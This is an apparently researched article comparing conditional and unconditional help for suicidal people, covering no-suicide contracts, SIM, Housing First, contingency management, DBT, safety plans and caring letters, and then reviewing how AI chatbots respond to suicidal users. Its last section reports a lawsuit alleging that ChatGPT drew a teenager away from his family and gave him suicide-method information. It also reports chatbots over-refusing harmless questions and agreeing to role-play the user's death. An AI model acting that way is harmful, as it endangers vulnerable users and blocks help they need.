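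Those percentages represent seven incidents among roughly 360 patients before and one among roughly 590 after. If the risk had stayed the same, chance would produce a difference this large less than 1% of the time. But if staff had failed to record two incidents in the later period, that probability would be about 5%.

Other things may also have changed on the unit over six years, such as the staff or the kinds of patients it admitted. Incidents of every type became less common, which could mean that contracts improved behaviour in general or that the unit became calmer for another reason. Jones and colleagues also counted suicidal talk as an incident, so a teenager who kept quiet about suicidal thoughts to avoid closer supervision would have lowered the count, just like one who felt better.

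### Serenity Integrated Mentoring

Serenity Integrated Mentoring (SIM) placed police officers in English community mental health teams to work with patients who often used emergency services. Paul Jennings, then a police sergeant, designed it on the Isle of Wight. Eight women there accounted for 54 of 165 detentions under section 136 of the Mental Health Act, which lets police take someone who seems mentally ill from a public place to a place of safety. All eight had a diagnosis of borderline personality disorder and a history of abuse, neglect, domestic violence or abandonment.

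A police officer joined some of the women's meetings with their mental health workers and talked to the women about the consequences of their behaviour. A patient who kept using emergency services in ways staff considered inappropriate risked arrest, a court order or discharge from mental health care.

*Multi-agency pilot intervention for high intensity service users of emergency public services*, which Jennings co-wrote, covers four of the women. Police had detained them 35 times in the year before the pilot. Detentions fell by 66% after a year and by 100% after 18 months. Average visits to emergency departments fell from 12 to 4, and ambulance call-outs from 7.5 to 3. All the professionals involved thought the benefits outweighed any harm.

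Threats seemed to change some of the women's behaviour. One stopped her disruptive behaviour towards emergency services after "a final threat of arrest and legal intervention". The service discharged another because she would not follow her treatment plan. She soon asked to return and later made much better progress, but with a different mental health worker outside the programme, who may deserve some of the credit.

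The pilot had no control group, and nobody asked the women what they thought of it. They were chosen because they had used emergency services unusually often. People picked for an extreme year tend to have a more ordinary one next (regression to the mean), so some of the fall would probably have happened without the pilot.

The pilot's published figures also left out two of the six women invited, and the reasons are disputed. The organisers said that one declined and the other was unsuitable because she would not engage. In *Criminalising Distress*, a report for the campaigning health charity Medact, Aked, Bailey and colleagues (2024) say that one of the two left the scheme and later died, and that the other was detained in hospital. If they are right, the figures omitted the two worst outcomes. They also quote Hampshire police, whose officers had run the pilot, as later calling its results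 "not remotely accurate".

A later comparison in London gives little reason to credit SIM with the fall. *A feasibility assessment of Serenity Integrated Mentoring (SIM) implementation in London, England* (Anokhina, Martin and colleagues) compared SIM patients with ten similar patients in a borough without it. Emergency department visits and section 136 detentions fell in both groups, and the trends did not differ detectably. The abstract reports 22 SIM patients, but the recruitment figures add up to 11. Either number is too small to rule out a real benefit.

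Both evaluations relied mainly on counts of emergency contacts. A patient who feels better will call less often, but so will one who is still suicidal and afraid of arrest.

### The campaign and the national response

SIM spread quickly despite this thin evidence. NHS England, which leads the country's health service, endorsed it in 2016, and by 2021 about half of England's mental health trusts were using some version of it. That April, the StopSIM Coalition (2021), a group of patients and their allies, called on NHS England to halt SIM and review its safety, legality and evidence. The coalition objected to using police as a "coercive" influence and to agencies jointly withholding potentially life-saving care. A patients' network supporting the campaign warned that people would have another reason not to ask for help if they expected repeated calls to lead to police contact.

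NHS England told trusts to review their use of SIM. In March 2023 it ruled that they must stop using SIM and similar models. The letter in which NHS England (2023) announced this also banned some practices that were not unique to SIM:

- contracts about behaviour, for example with a threat to remove access to services
- threats to withhold or withdraw services to get patients to behave as staff want
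- plans telling staff not to see a patient in an emergency
- criminal sanctions for seeking help often

The letter's wording seems broad enough to cover an NHS mental health team that refuses to see a suicidal patient without a no-suicide promise. The letter did not end all joint work with the police, which it describes as critical.

The letter relied on NICE's guideline NG225, *Self-harm* (2024), first published in 2022. Under NG225, professionals should not use "aversive treatment, punitive approaches or criminal justice approaches" for frequent self-harm. They also should not use risk categories to decide who gets treatment, or withhold psychological help because of a person's diagnosis or substance misuse.

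NICE had no trials of punitive approaches, so its committee relied on its members' knowledge that such approaches count as malpractice and often cause harm, including more self-harm or suicide. The rule therefore reflects what experienced clinicians and patients consider unacceptable, and is not an estimate of how much damage punitive care does. It is still sensible, because the patients are at high risk and the people promoting penalties never showed that penalties help.

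In *Why NHS England's failure to publish our co-produced policy is a betrayal*, StopSIM Coalition members who had worked with NHS England on the trusts' reviews wrote that six trusts had stopped using SIM or similar models, fourteen still used key features of SIM, and five had changed little except perhaps the name. The coalition and the charity Centre for Mental Health (2023) criticised NHS England for sending a letter instead of publishing the fuller document it had produced with the campaigners.

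### Sobriety first or housing first

Homelessness services provide a much better test of conditions because researchers have randomly assigned people to different rules. The older approach, treatment first, requires people to accept psychiatric treatment and stop using alcohol and drugs before they get a permanent home. Housing First offers a flat straight away, with support that the tenant can largely accept or refuse. Tenants usually still have to pay part of the rent and meet staff regularly.

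Tsemberis, Gulcur and Nakae (2004), in *Housing First, Consumer Choice, and Harm Reduction for Homeless Individuals With a Dual Diagnosis*, assigned 225 homeless people with mental illness in New York to either Housing First or a treatment-first approach. Over two years, the Housing First group got homes earlier and stayed in them more reliably. The treatment-first group used more treatment for substance misuse, so the condition did lead people to do part of what was required. But the two groups did not differ in substance use or psychiatric symptoms.

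A much larger Canadian trial, At Home/Chez Soi, compared Housing First with the services already available. Stergiopoulos and colleagues reported in 2015 on 1,198 participants with moderate needs in four cities. Those offered Housing First spent 63% to 77% of days in stable housing, depending on the city, compared with 24% to 39% for the others, but their health-related quality of life improved no more than the others' did.

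The Canadian trial also measured suicidal behaviour, and Aquin and colleagues reported in 2017 that suicidal ideation fell in both groups, with no difference between them. Over two years, 11.9% of the Housing First group and 10.5% of the comparison group attempted suicide. Dropping the conditions got people housed but had no measurable effect on how suicidal they were.

These trials do not isolate the effect of the condition. Housing First also provided flats and support teams that the comparison groups often lacked, and in Canada not all the existing services required sobriety. A condition might work better if everyone who met it were given a flat.

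Milby and colleagues tested something close to that in Alabama in *To House or Not to House* (2005). They assigned 196 homeless people dependent on cocaine to housing that required clean drug tests, housing without that requirement, or no housing from the programme. All three groups received day treatment. After adjustment for treatment attendance, the group whose housing depended on clean tests was abstinent more often than the group with unconditional housing. Housing and employment improved in all three groups. The condition therefore seems to have helped with the behaviour it targeted, even though participants could lose their flats.

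### Rewards for verified behaviour

Contingency management is a treatment that rewards a person each time a test confirms a particular behaviour. In a typical programme for cocaine users, patients give urine samples twice a week. Each drug-free sample earns a voucher or a chance to win a prize, and the rewards grow with each consecutive drug-free sample. A positive or missed test earns nothing and resets the reward to its starting level, but the patient's counselling continues.

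The rewards work while they are being offered. In 2005, Petry and colleagues reported on a trial of 415 stimulant users at American community clinics. Of those offered prizes, 49% stayed in treatment for all 12 weeks, compared with 35% of those who received only usual care. About 19% of the prize group were abstinent for the whole 12 weeks, compared with 5% of the others.

Much of the benefit fades when the rewards stop. Ginley and colleagues (2021) combined 23 trials that retested people after the rewards ended, typically about six months later. People who had received contingency management had 22% higher odds of abstinence (confidence interval 1% to 44%). In a British trial (Tappin and colleagues, 2022), pregnant smokers could earn up to £400 in vouchers for engaging with a stop-smoking service and quitting. Tests confirmed that 27% of those offered vouchers had stopped by late pregnancy,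 compared with 12% of those who were not. Six months after the birth, the figures were 6% and 4%.

A temporary change can still be valuable, particularly in pregnancy. It might also be valuable in a suicidal crisis, but no test can confirm that someone has stopped thinking about suicide. A service that paid people for reporting no suicidal thoughts would pay them whether or not the report was true.

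Washburn, Richardt and colleagues (2012), in *Psychotherapeutic approaches to non-suicidal self-injury in adolescents*, recommend contingency management for self-injury in place of no-harm agreements, which they call "either ineffective or harmful". By contingency management they mean changing whatever in a young person's surroundings keeps the behaviour going, rather than rewarding the person with vouchers. They base the recommendation on clinical guides because they found no treatment designed and evaluated specifically for adolescents who injure themselves without suicidal intent.

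### The 24-hour rule

Dialectical behaviour therapy (DBT) applies some of the same reasoning to self-harm. Marsha Linehan developed it for chronically suicidal people with borderline personality disorder. Patients have individual therapy and a class in skills such as tolerating distress, and can phone their therapist between sessions for help using those skills. Therapists encourage patients to call before they injure themselves (Prada, Perroud and colleagues, 2018, *Strategies to Deal With Suicide and Non-suicidal Self-Injury in Borderline Personality Disorder*).

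If a patient has already self-harmed or attempted suicide, the therapist offers no extra contact for 24 hours. Psychotherapy Academy's *The 24-hour rule in DBT*, a training course, gives two reasons. The first is that coaching is meant to help a patient find an alternative to self-harm, and it comes too late once the patient has dealt with the distress by self-harming. The second is that a long, sympathetic call straight afterwards could reward the self-harm and make it more likely next time. A patient who can get the same call by phoning before self-harming has a reason to do that instead.

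The rule applies only to contact between sessions, and DBT therapists do not use it with adolescents. *Dialectical Behavior Therapy*, an article in the American psychiatry newsletter The Carlat Report, explains that someone else fills in during the 24 hours so that the patient "is never actually abandoned". At the next session, therapist and patient work through what led to the self-harm, step by step.

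Patients also know DBT's rules before they start, since treatment begins only after they sign an agreement about what it involves. The Carlat Report warns that breaking the rules may end the therapy, so the agreement is a real condition, though it concerns taking part in treatment rather than promising to stay alive.

Trials have found that DBT as a whole reduces self-harm in adults with borderline personality disorder, but this does not show that the 24-hour rule helps. Prada and colleagues say that the effects of DBT's separate parts on suicidal behaviour are still hard to assess. *Reviewing the availability, efficacy and clinical utility of Telepsychology* found no randomised trial of what phone coaching adds, or of pausing it. In one study it describes, patients who had more contact between sessions were more satisfied and more likely to stay in treatment. That is weak evidence against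 restricting contact, because patients who get on well with their therapist may call more.

The rule could also encourage concealment. A patient who has just self-harmed and badly wants to talk to her therapist can do so only if she hides what happened. But a patient who admits to an urge gets more help. DBT restricts contact after self-harm, whereas support that becomes conditional when someone mentions suicide restricts it after a disclosure.

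The same theory of rewards can also justify giving attention without waiting for a crisis, as caring contacts do. The Carlat Report's *Using DBT Skills in Everyday Clinical Practice* notes that hospital patients may escalate their behaviour if staff tell them the call button is only for emergencies. It recommends that a nurse or technician visit them briefly every hour or so instead.

### Why some conditions may work better

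| Arrangement | Condition | What the person may gain or lose | Measured result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Discharge after self-harm | Stopping self-harm | Health or social care | No trial found |
| Utah ward | Keeping a contract or showing set behaviours | Privileges, lighter supervision | Seven suicidal incidents before, one after |
| SIM | Using emergency services less | Mental health care, freedom from prosecution | Emergency use fell, with or without SIM |
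| Treatment-first housing | Sobriety and treatment | A permanent home | Less stable housing, similar substance use and symptoms |
| Housing tied to drug tests | Clean tests | A flat from the programme | More abstinence, similar gains in housing |
| Contingency management | Verified abstinence | Vouchers or prizes | More abstinence, much of it temporary |
| DBT's 24-hour rule | No self-harm in the past 24 hours | Extra contact with one's own therapist | Not tested separately |

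These arrangements differ in several ways at once, and no study of suicidal people seems to have tested each difference separately. Any explanation of why some did better is therefore an interpretation.

Rewards may work better than losses. In Szmukler and Appelbaum's hierarchy of pressures, a voucher is an inducement, while SIM relied on threats. A patient who fails to earn a voucher is no worse off than before and has little to resent or fear. But the Alabama participants could lose their flats, and the condition still seems to have increased abstinence, so conditions that threaten a loss do not always fail.

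Verification may matter more. A urine test shows what a person has done, so the usual way to earn the reward is to stop using the drug, whereas a no-suicide promise requires only words. But a service can also check the wrong thing. SIM's teams tracked emergency contacts, which can fall without patients needing any less help. The counts could also be incomplete because, as Anokhina and colleagues explain, police do not always record who was involved in an incident, and SIM teams could miss visits to hospitals outside their area.

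Agreeing to the rules in advance probably also helps. Someone who has helped to choose a rule may feel less reactance when it applies. DBT patients and people in contingency management learn the rules when they are well enough to consider them, and Utah's adolescents could write their own contracts. By contrast, the StopSIM Coalition reported that staff wrote some SIM plans without the patient's involvement or consent. Still, people in treatment-first housing programmes usually know the rules from the start, and that did not make the programmes successful.

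The difference that best fits the results is whether basic care continues when someone fails to meet a condition. Contingency management patients keep their counselling, DBT patients keep their sessions, and the Utah staff continued to watch every patient. The Alabama participants stayed in day treatment even if they lost their flats. But under treatment first, a person who cannot stop drinking may stay homeless, and a patient who failed SIM's conditions could lose mental health care altogether. This pattern comes from a handful of programmes for very different people, and there is little evidence on the 24-hour rule or the Utah contracts by themselves. But the pattern is also what we would expect, because the people least able to meet a condition are often those who most need the help, and they can keep getting it only if the service withholds something else when they fail.

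## Help that asks for nothing in return

A service can also help a suicidal person without attaching a condition. Someone who writes a safety plan prepares for a crisis but doesn't have to promise anything. Caring contacts are brief supportive messages that a service sends after a crisis, and the person doesn't have to reply. In adults, safety plans seem to reduce suicide attempts, at least when someone also phones the person afterwards. The results for caring contacts are more mixed.

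### The six steps of a safety plan

Barbara Stanley and Gregory Brown designed the best-known safety plan. A patient and a clinician write it together, in the patient's own words. In a crisis, the patient starts at the first step and keeps going until they feel safer, but someone in immediate danger should go straight to emergency help. *Safety Planning* lists the six steps. The entries on the right are invented examples for a woman who lives alone.

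| Step | What she writes |
|---|---|
| 1. Warning signs | I stop answering messages. I start thinking everyone would be better off without me. |
| 2. Things I can do alone | Walk the dog. Put on a radio comedy. |
| 3. People and places that take my mind off it | Thursday choir. The café on Mill Road. |
| 4. People I can ask for help | My sister Ana. Tom from work, who knows about last year. |
| 5. Professionals and services | Dr Shah's clinic in office hours. The crisis line at any time. The emergency department if I can't keep myself safe. |
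| 6. Making my home safer | Ana looks after the things I might use to hurt myself. |

The third step is useful when she can't face telling anyone, because at choir she can be among people without mentioning suicide. She lists Ana and Tom, by contrast, because she could tell them.

With a no-suicide contract, the woman would promise not to harm herself, but she would have nothing to do at two in the morning, when she can't sleep and the thoughts are getting worse. The plan gives her several things to try, and if one fails she can go on to the next. She can't break the plan by becoming suicidal, since that is when she is supposed to use it. She should therefore have less reason to hide a relapse from her clinician, though no study seems to have measured whether people with plans are more honest.

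No-suicide contracts and safety plans can overlap in practice. The written contract that Hansen and colleagues described also included emergency numbers and steps to take in a crisis. But Stanley argued in HCPLive's *Safety Planning Intervention Linked to Reduced Suicidal Behavior, Improved Treatment Engagement* that a no-suicide contract isn't a real contract, because only the patient gives anything. A clinician who helps write a safety plan gives the patient practical support, and asks how likely the patient is to use each step so that together they can replace any that won't work.

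### The commitment to treatment statement

Rudd, Mandrusiak and Joiner, who argued against no-suicide contracts in 2006, proposed replacing them with a commitment to treatment statement. In it, the patient agrees to take an active part in care but does not promise to stay alive. Taking part includes coming to sessions, setting goals, speaking openly about negative feelings, doing tasks between sessions and using a crisis response plan when necessary.

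A patient can keep this commitment while feeling suicidal, and telling the therapist about those feelings is part of keeping it. But it still requires the patient to attend sessions. If the therapist ended treatment because the patient missed them, the support would be conditional, as it can be under the agreement that patients sign before dialectical behaviour therapy. No trial seems to have tested the commitment statement by itself.

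### Do safety plans reduce suicide attempts?

The Army trial found fewer attempts among soldiers with a crisis response plan than among those with a contract, but it was small. *Comparison of the Safety Planning Intervention With Follow-up vs Usual Care* (Stanley, Brown and colleagues, 2018) covered far more people. It compared veterans' emergency departments that offered suicidal patients a safety plan and follow-up phone calls with departments that gave usual care. Over the next six months, patients with a plan had 45% fewer suicidal behaviours and were more than twice as likely to attend an outpatient mental health appointment. About 3% of patients with a plan showed any suicidal behaviour, compared with 5% of those given usual care, a difference of about two patients in every hundred.

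The review *Safety Planning for Youth in the Emergency Department Who Have Suicide Risk* calls this a landmark randomised trial, but it was a cohort comparison. No one randomly assigned patients to receive a plan, so the departments that offered plans may have differed in other ways, such as their patients or how keen their staff were.

*Safety Planning vs Standard Care for Suicide Prevention After Pretrial Jail Detention* (Weinstock, Jones and colleagues, 2025) reports a large randomised trial that recruited 800 people in two American jails who had attempted suicide or had suicidal thoughts with some intent in the past month. Half were assigned to get a safety plan in jail and then phone calls from the same clinician over the six months after release. Both groups got a year of monitoring, with emergency referral if needed. The analysis covered the 655 people released into the community.

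Those with a plan had 42% fewer suicide events, a count that included attempts, preparations for an attempt and hospital stays (rate ratio 0.58, 95% confidence interval 0.45 to 0.78). They had 55% fewer attempts. But they were no more likely to get through the year without any event:

| Suicide events in the year after release | Comparison group (313) | Plan and calls (342) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 46.6% | 45.3% |
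| One | 18.8% | 20.5% |
| Two to nine | 25.9% | 30.7% |
| Ten or more | 8.6% | 3.5% |

The benefit came mainly from fewer people having ten or more events (12, compared with 27). Weinstock and colleagues checked that a few extreme counts did not account for the result. The plan may therefore have helped people in repeated crisis get through some of those crises safely, without preventing a first one. It's unclear how, since people with a plan did not use more treatment, and neither better problem-solving nor a stronger sense of belonging explained much of the effect. The trial was too small to show whether plans prevent deaths. Three people across both groups died by confirmed suicide.

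A 2021 meta-analysis of safety plans in adults, by Nuij and colleagues, fits this picture. It found a relative risk of suicidal behaviour of 0.57 (confidence interval 0.41 to 0.80), meaning the risk was 43% lower than without a plan. Garbacka and Bzowska point out that Nuij and colleagues found no effect on suicidal thoughts. This makes sense if a plan changes what people do in a crisis but not how often they have one. The studies had to have a control group but not random assignment, so the estimate may share the weaknesses of the veterans' comparison.

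The effect of the plan is also hard to separate from that of the phone calls. *Suicide prevention in primary health care among socially vulnerable populations*, a 2026 review, found that plans generally did better as part of wider care with follow-up than alone. The US Department of Veterans Affairs made safety planning compulsory for staff in its emergency departments. *Is the Veterans Affairs Suicide Prevention in Emergency Department Intervention Associated With Improved Mental Health Attendance and All-Cause Mortality Outcomes* (2025) found that patients who got a plan were no more likely to attend a mental health appointment within 30 days, but had 26% lower odds of dying from any cause within a year. However, staff may have been less likely to complete a plan with patients who were very ill or in a hurry to leave, and the analysis did not look at suicide deaths separately.

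There is no good evidence that safety planning benefits children and adolescents. Albaum, Irwin and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Planning Interventions for Suicide Prevention in Children and Adolescents*, pooled five studies and found no reduction in suicidal thoughts, attempts or return visits to hospital. The studies had between 36 and 250 participants, and only three or four measured each outcome, so the analysis could easily have missed a worthwhile effect. Most studies also combined the plan with something else, such as a family session.

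*Comparison of crisis response planning and treatment as usual for active duty*, a protocol published in 2024, describes another military trial that may help. It uses a stepped-wedge design, in which groups switch from usual care to the new method at different times and in random order. Researchers follow service members for a year after they see a clinician who has or has not been trained in crisis response planning. The trial was still under way when the protocol appeared. Even a clear result may be hard to interpret, because untrained clinicians may already be writing safety plans, asking for promises or both.

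### When the plan becomes a form

The psychiatrist Allan House has questioned whether any of this applies to people who come to hospital after self-harm. In *Self-harm and suicide in adults*, he notes that the Royal College of Psychiatrists recommended a safety plan for all of them but cited only one supporting study, a review of 48 American case notes. The only British randomised trial of something similar tested a "volitional help sheet", which has many features of a safety plan, and found no difference in repeat self-harm after six months.

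House also worried that staff would treat the plan as a formality. A patient may have nobody to list, or the relatives on the list may be part of the problem. If no service follows up, a plan can leave the person feeling that staff have left them to deal with the whole problem alone. House acknowledged that nobody knew how often this happens.

A safety plan can start to resemble a form, as it does at a hospital in Omaha. *Safety Planning* describes the hospital's worksheet, which has a printed list of coping strategies to circle, such as counting to ten or wrapping oneself in a blanket. Staff ask patients to fill it in during their free time and put it in the medical record before discharge. The worksheet also includes a useful question, which contracts tend to leave out, about what might stop the patient from following the plan. In a separate study of discharged psychiatric patients, 96%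 still had their plan a week later but only 37% had used it, though some of the others may not have needed it.

A patient whose badly written plan turns out to be useless hasn't broken a promise. The plan would be more like a contract if staff refused to discharge anyone who left the form blank, because patients would then have a reason to write whatever would let them go home.

### Letters to people who had refused treatment

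Safety plans require a conversation, but some people leave hospital wanting nothing more to do with mental health services. Jerome Motto, a psychiatrist in San Francisco, tried writing to them. Motto thought regular contact with someone who cared would make a suicidal person feel less isolated. He also thought that the other person had to make the first move and that the contact "must make no demands". *A Randomized Controlled Trial of Postcrisis Suicide Prevention* (Motto and Bostrom, 2001) reported what happened to these patients over 15 years.

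Between 1969 and 1974, his team interviewed 3,005 people admitted to nine psychiatric units for depression or suicidal thoughts or behaviour. Thirty days after discharge, 843 had declined further treatment or dropped out. The researchers randomly assigned these people to receive either letters or no further contact.

The letters came from the person who had interviewed the patient in hospital. A typical one said "we hope things are going well for you" and added that a note back would be welcome. The researchers typed each letter individually, varied the wording and answered anything the patient had written. They avoided asking for information or suggesting that the patient do anything. They sent a letter every month for four months, every two months for the next eight, and every three months for another four years, 24 in all.

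| Time since discharge | Suicides among 389 people sent letters | Suicides among 454 people not sent letters |
|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 4 (1.0%) | 10 (2.2%) |
| 2 years | 7 (1.8%) | 16 (3.5%) |
| 5 years | 15 (3.9%) | 21 (4.6%) |
| 15 years | 25 (6.4%) | 26 (5.7%) |

After two years, the suicide rate was about half as high among people who had been getting letters. The p-value was 0.043 on a one-tailed test, which can detect a difference only in the expected direction. The more usual two-tailed test would give about 0.09. Over five years, the difference was not significant on either test.

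The difference began to shrink while the letters were still arriving. From the third year to the fifth, eight people in the letter group died by suicide and five in the other group. By the 14th year the overall rates were the same. Motto and Bostrom thought the protection wore off as the letters became less frequent and then stopped. The letters may also have delayed some suicides without preventing them, or the early difference may have been chance.

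The uneven group sizes are another reason for caution. If each person had an equal chance of getting letters, a split as uneven as 389 to 454 would happen only about once in 40 trials. Motto and Bostrom may have planned unequal groups, but they don't explain the difference. They counted anyone who had been "contacted at all" in the letter group. If they left out people they could not reach, the letter group would look safer than it was, because people who are hard to trace may be at particularly high risk.

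Only 11 of the 389 people sent letters asked the researchers to stop, and the researchers did. About a quarter wrote back with thanks or other positive comments. One was surprised to get a letter, having thought that "when a patient left the hospital your concern ended there". Some patients later asked the letter writer to help them get back into treatment, because they felt embarrassed about having refused it. They might have lost this way back if the hospital had cut off contact when they refused.

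### Later trials of caring contacts

Later researchers have tried postcards, text messages and phone calls, with less consistent results. *Mechanisms of brief contact interventions in clinical populations* reports that in a trial of 2,300 patients in Iran, those who got postcards made significantly fewer suicide attempts. It also describes a British pilot trial in which people who got a leaflet, calls and letters had more repeat self-harm. The researchers counted hospital visits, so the contact might have done harm, or it might have made people more willing to come to hospital when they hurt themselves.

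Text messages have also had mixed results. *One Size Does Not Fit All* reports that in a trial of suicidal military personnel, those who got caring texts were less likely to have any suicidal thoughts over the next year and made fewer suicide attempts. But House notes that their emergency visits for self-harm did not fall.

Skopp, Smolenski and colleagues combined six randomised trials with 6,218 participants in *Caring contacts for suicide prevention*. After a year, suicide attempts were less common among people who got caring contacts. The results for deaths were compatible with either an increase or a decrease. An editorial, *Brief interventions in suicide prevention across the continuum of care*, reports that two trials had found fewer suicides after two years and one had found more.

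The largest study, *Caring Letters Sent by a Clinician or Peer to At-Risk Veterans* (Reger, Legler and colleagues, 2024), found no effect on suicide attempts. It followed people who had called the US Veterans Crisis Line. The service sent each of them nine cards over a year, signed at random by either a clinician or a fellow veteran, and it made no difference who signed.

To test whether the cards helped at all, Reger and colleagues compared 87,926 calls that led to cards with 139,576 that did not, mostly from before the programme began. In the year after the call, 7.7% of people who got cards and 7.8% of those who did not attempted suicide. The adjusted hazard ratio was 1.02 (confidence interval 0.95 to 1.09), which makes a large benefit or harm unlikely. This part of the study was not randomised, and the pandemic had changed people's lives and their access to care. But people who got cards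 were more likely to use mental health care afterwards, and only 70 of more than 94,000 opted out. MDedge's *What Effect Can Caring Message Intervention Have* describes a similar pattern in another analysis of letters to veterans.

Two differences between the studies might explain the weaker result among veterans. The veterans had just asked for help, whereas Motto's patients had turned it down. The veterans' cards also came from strangers, while Motto's letters came from someone who had spent two to four hours with the patient and answered their replies. A personal letter may matter most to someone who expects no further contact, though no trial has tested this directly.

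Unconditional offers of help can still do harm. In a trial of 18,644 American outpatients (Simon, 2022), some were offered online training in coping skills. They were free to ignore the offer, and most did. Over 18 months, 3.9% of those offered the training harmed themselves or died by self-harm, compared with 3.3% of those who got only usual care, a statistically significant difference. A separate offer of care management made no difference. A service should therefore test even a well-meant message before sending it to thousands of people.

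### The missing comparison

These trials show that contact without demands can be safe and is sometimes useful, but they don't show that adding demands would have made it less safe or useful. Motto believed that his letters worked partly because they asked for nothing, but his comparison group got no letters, so we don't know whether letters urging patients to book an appointment would have worked less well, just as well or better.

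The wider research has the same gap. *Effectiveness of brief interventions and contacts after suicide attempt* (Homan, Marciniak and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 36 randomised trials of short therapies, safety plans, phone calls, postcards and similar help. People who got such help had lower odds of another attempt (odds ratio 0.72, confidence interval 0.54 to 0.95). When Homan and colleagues adjusted for small negative trials that might have gone unpublished, the estimate weakened to 0.84 and was no longer significant, though they considered this adjustment unreliable. The comparison groups got usual care, a place on a waiting list, another treatment, or no calls or cards. No trial gave its comparison group the same help with a condition attached.

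Milby and colleagues made that kind of comparison in Alabama, where some homeless cocaine users had to pass drug tests to keep their housing and others did not. No trial seems to have made the same comparison for help offered to suicidal people. An ethics board might well refuse to let researchers add a condition to a service that has none. A trial would be easier to justify at a service that already has a condition, which researchers could drop for a random half of its users. Nobody would get less help than before, and the researchers could compare how many people in each half attempted suicide, found further care or stopped using the service.

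## What AI assistants do when a user mentions suicide

OpenAI has said that more than a million of ChatGPT's 800 million weekly users express suicidal thoughts in their conversations, according to Engadget's *ChatGPT can reach out to a friend if you're at risk*. In tests, the leading assistants almost always recommend outside help when a user openly states suicidal thoughts. They differ much more in what they do if the user refuses that help.

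### Five different behaviours

Arguments about chatbot safety often mix up five things an assistant might do when a user says they have been thinking about killing themselves.

| Behaviour | What the assistant does | Can he keep talking about how he feels? |
|---|---|---|
| Refusing dangerous information | Declines to answer a question that could help him harm himself | Yes |
| Referral | Recommends a crisis line, a clinician or someone he trusts | Yes |
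| Repeated referral | Recommends outside help again after he has said no | Yes |
| Ending the conversation | Closes the chat or stops replying | No, whatever he does |
| Helpline requirement | Will not continue until he contacts a crisis line or says he has | Only if he does so |

Only the helpline requirement makes support conditional, because it makes further conversation depend on something the user does. An assistant that refuses to discuss suicide methods can still spend an hour talking with him about why he wants to die.

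An assistant that refuses too many questions about suicide may fail to direct users to help. HealthDay's *Chatbots Give Users 'Inconsistent' Info on Suicide, Study Finds* (2025) describes a study in which Ryan McBain of the research organisation RAND and his colleagues asked ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini 30 questions about suicide, 100 times each. The chatbots avoided direct answers to the most dangerous questions, but ChatGPT also tended to decline harmless ones, such as which online resources are best for someone with suicidal thoughts.

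Newer models still have gaps in what they refuse. Digital Trends' *AI chatbots are safer than before* reports that the nonprofit Transluce simulated over 50,000 conversations with 77 versions of AI models. Transluce found that the models almost never explicitly encouraged suicide, but frequently agreed to write fiction or role-play about the user's own death.

### OpenAI's rules

The best-known history of OpenAI's rules comes from people suing the company. Adam Raine, a 16-year-old in California, died by suicide in April 2025 after months of conversations with ChatGPT. His parents' lawyers, Edelson PC, set out the case in their *First Amended Complaint* in October 2025.

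According to the Raines' complaint, OpenAI originally instructed ChatGPT in 2022 to refuse questions about self-harm outright, with a reply such as "I can't answer that". On 8 May 2024, OpenAI replaced this with an instruction to "provide a space for users to feel heard and understood" and never to "change or quit the conversation". In February 2025, the Raines say, OpenAI removed suicide and self-harm from its list of disallowed content and instead told ChatGPT to take extra care in risky situations.

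The plaintiffs' complaint describes the 2022 rule as covering questions about self-harm, but *News Alert* (2025), a summary of their amended case, says that ChatGPT was to refuse self-harm conversations outright. If the rule covered only questions, ChatGPT could still have talked to a suicidal user about his feelings.

OpenAI's Model Spec is the public document that describes how the company wants its models to behave. The version dated 27 October 2025 says that in discussions of mental health the assistant "should never change or quit the conversation" (OpenAI, 2025). It also tells the assistant to gently encourage users to seek more support, to give crisis resources when appropriate, and not to normalise harmful behaviour.

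The document includes sample replies to an American user who says he might kill himself. The approved reply expresses sympathy, suggests talking to someone he trusts, and gives contact details for two crisis services. OpenAI marks three other replies as violations. One changes the subject, and another tells him that life has many good things in it. The third says only that the assistant isn't a therapist and that he should find one or call a crisis line, without expressing any sympathy.

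OpenAI published this version on 27 October 2025, after Adam's death, so some of its wording may not have applied to his conversations. Five days earlier, the plaintiffs had said that the guidelines had not changed since he died.

The instruction to stay is also only a default. OpenAI ranks its rules by authority, and both users and outside developers who build products on its models can explicitly override this one. A developer could therefore tell the model to require users to call a crisis line, unless a higher-ranking rule prevented it.

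On 29 October 2026, OpenAI reorganised the Model Spec around five values: faithfulness to human intent, reducing harm, honesty, human agency and care. Infobae's *ChatGPT ahora tiene su propio manual de ética y valores* (2026) describes the main changes and mentions none to the guidance on suicide, though it notes that an August version had clarified how to deal with teenagers. In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz compared the old and new texts and found them similar in philosophy and practice. OpenAI therefore seems unlikely to have reversed its approach to suicidal users, though neither account discusses the instruction to stay.

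Other OpenAI statements describe referring users to support without setting a condition. In December 2025, OpenAI's *Updating Model Spec with teen protections* said that ChatGPT should urge teenagers at imminent risk to contact emergency services or crisis resources. OpenAI's *ChatGPT recognize context in sensitive conversations*, from May 2026, describes training the model to notice risk that builds over several messages, so it can refuse harmful requests, calm the situation and guide the user towards support.

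That month OpenAI also introduced Trusted Contact, which lets an adult name another adult whom the company may alert. If the system detects a serious risk, ChatGPT first tells the user that their contact may be alerted and encourages them to reach out to that person themselves. Trained staff then review the case, and if they agree the risk is serious, OpenAI sends the contact a short message without a transcript. NPR (2026) found the feature hard to discover. None of the several users NPR asked had heard of the feature from ChatGPT, and a new user saw no mention of it while setting up an account.

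Trusted Contact does not affect whether the conversation continues, so it doesn't make support conditional. But disclosing suicidal thoughts can lead to an alert, and some users may play down their thoughts to avoid one, as some participants in Knorr and Ammerman's study considered doing to avoid a researcher's call. Users can also avoid alerts by not choosing a contact, which may make the feature less likely to deter disclosure but also less useful.

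### Anthropic and Meta

In August 2025, Anthropic gave some Claude models the ability to end a conversation in rare cases where a user is persistently abusive or keeps making harmful requests. It instructed Claude not to use this ability when someone might be at imminent risk of harming themselves or others. Claude should therefore not end a conversation with a suicidal user who insults it.

Meta took a more restrictive approach with teenagers. Also in August 2025, it said it was training its chatbots not to discuss suicide or self-harm with them and to direct them to expert resources instead. This is not a helpline requirement, because calling a crisis line doesn't change what a teenager can discuss with the chatbot. Suicide remains off limits, and other subjects remain open.

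### The Raine lawsuit

The Raines argue that ChatGPT harmed their son by staying engaged. In their account, he first used it for help with homework, and it became his closest confidant. They say it told him that it understood him better than his brother did, discouraged him from letting his family see a warning sign, and gave him information about suicide methods. They write in their complaint that as he confided in it, ChatGPT "never shut the conversation down or redirected him elsewhere".

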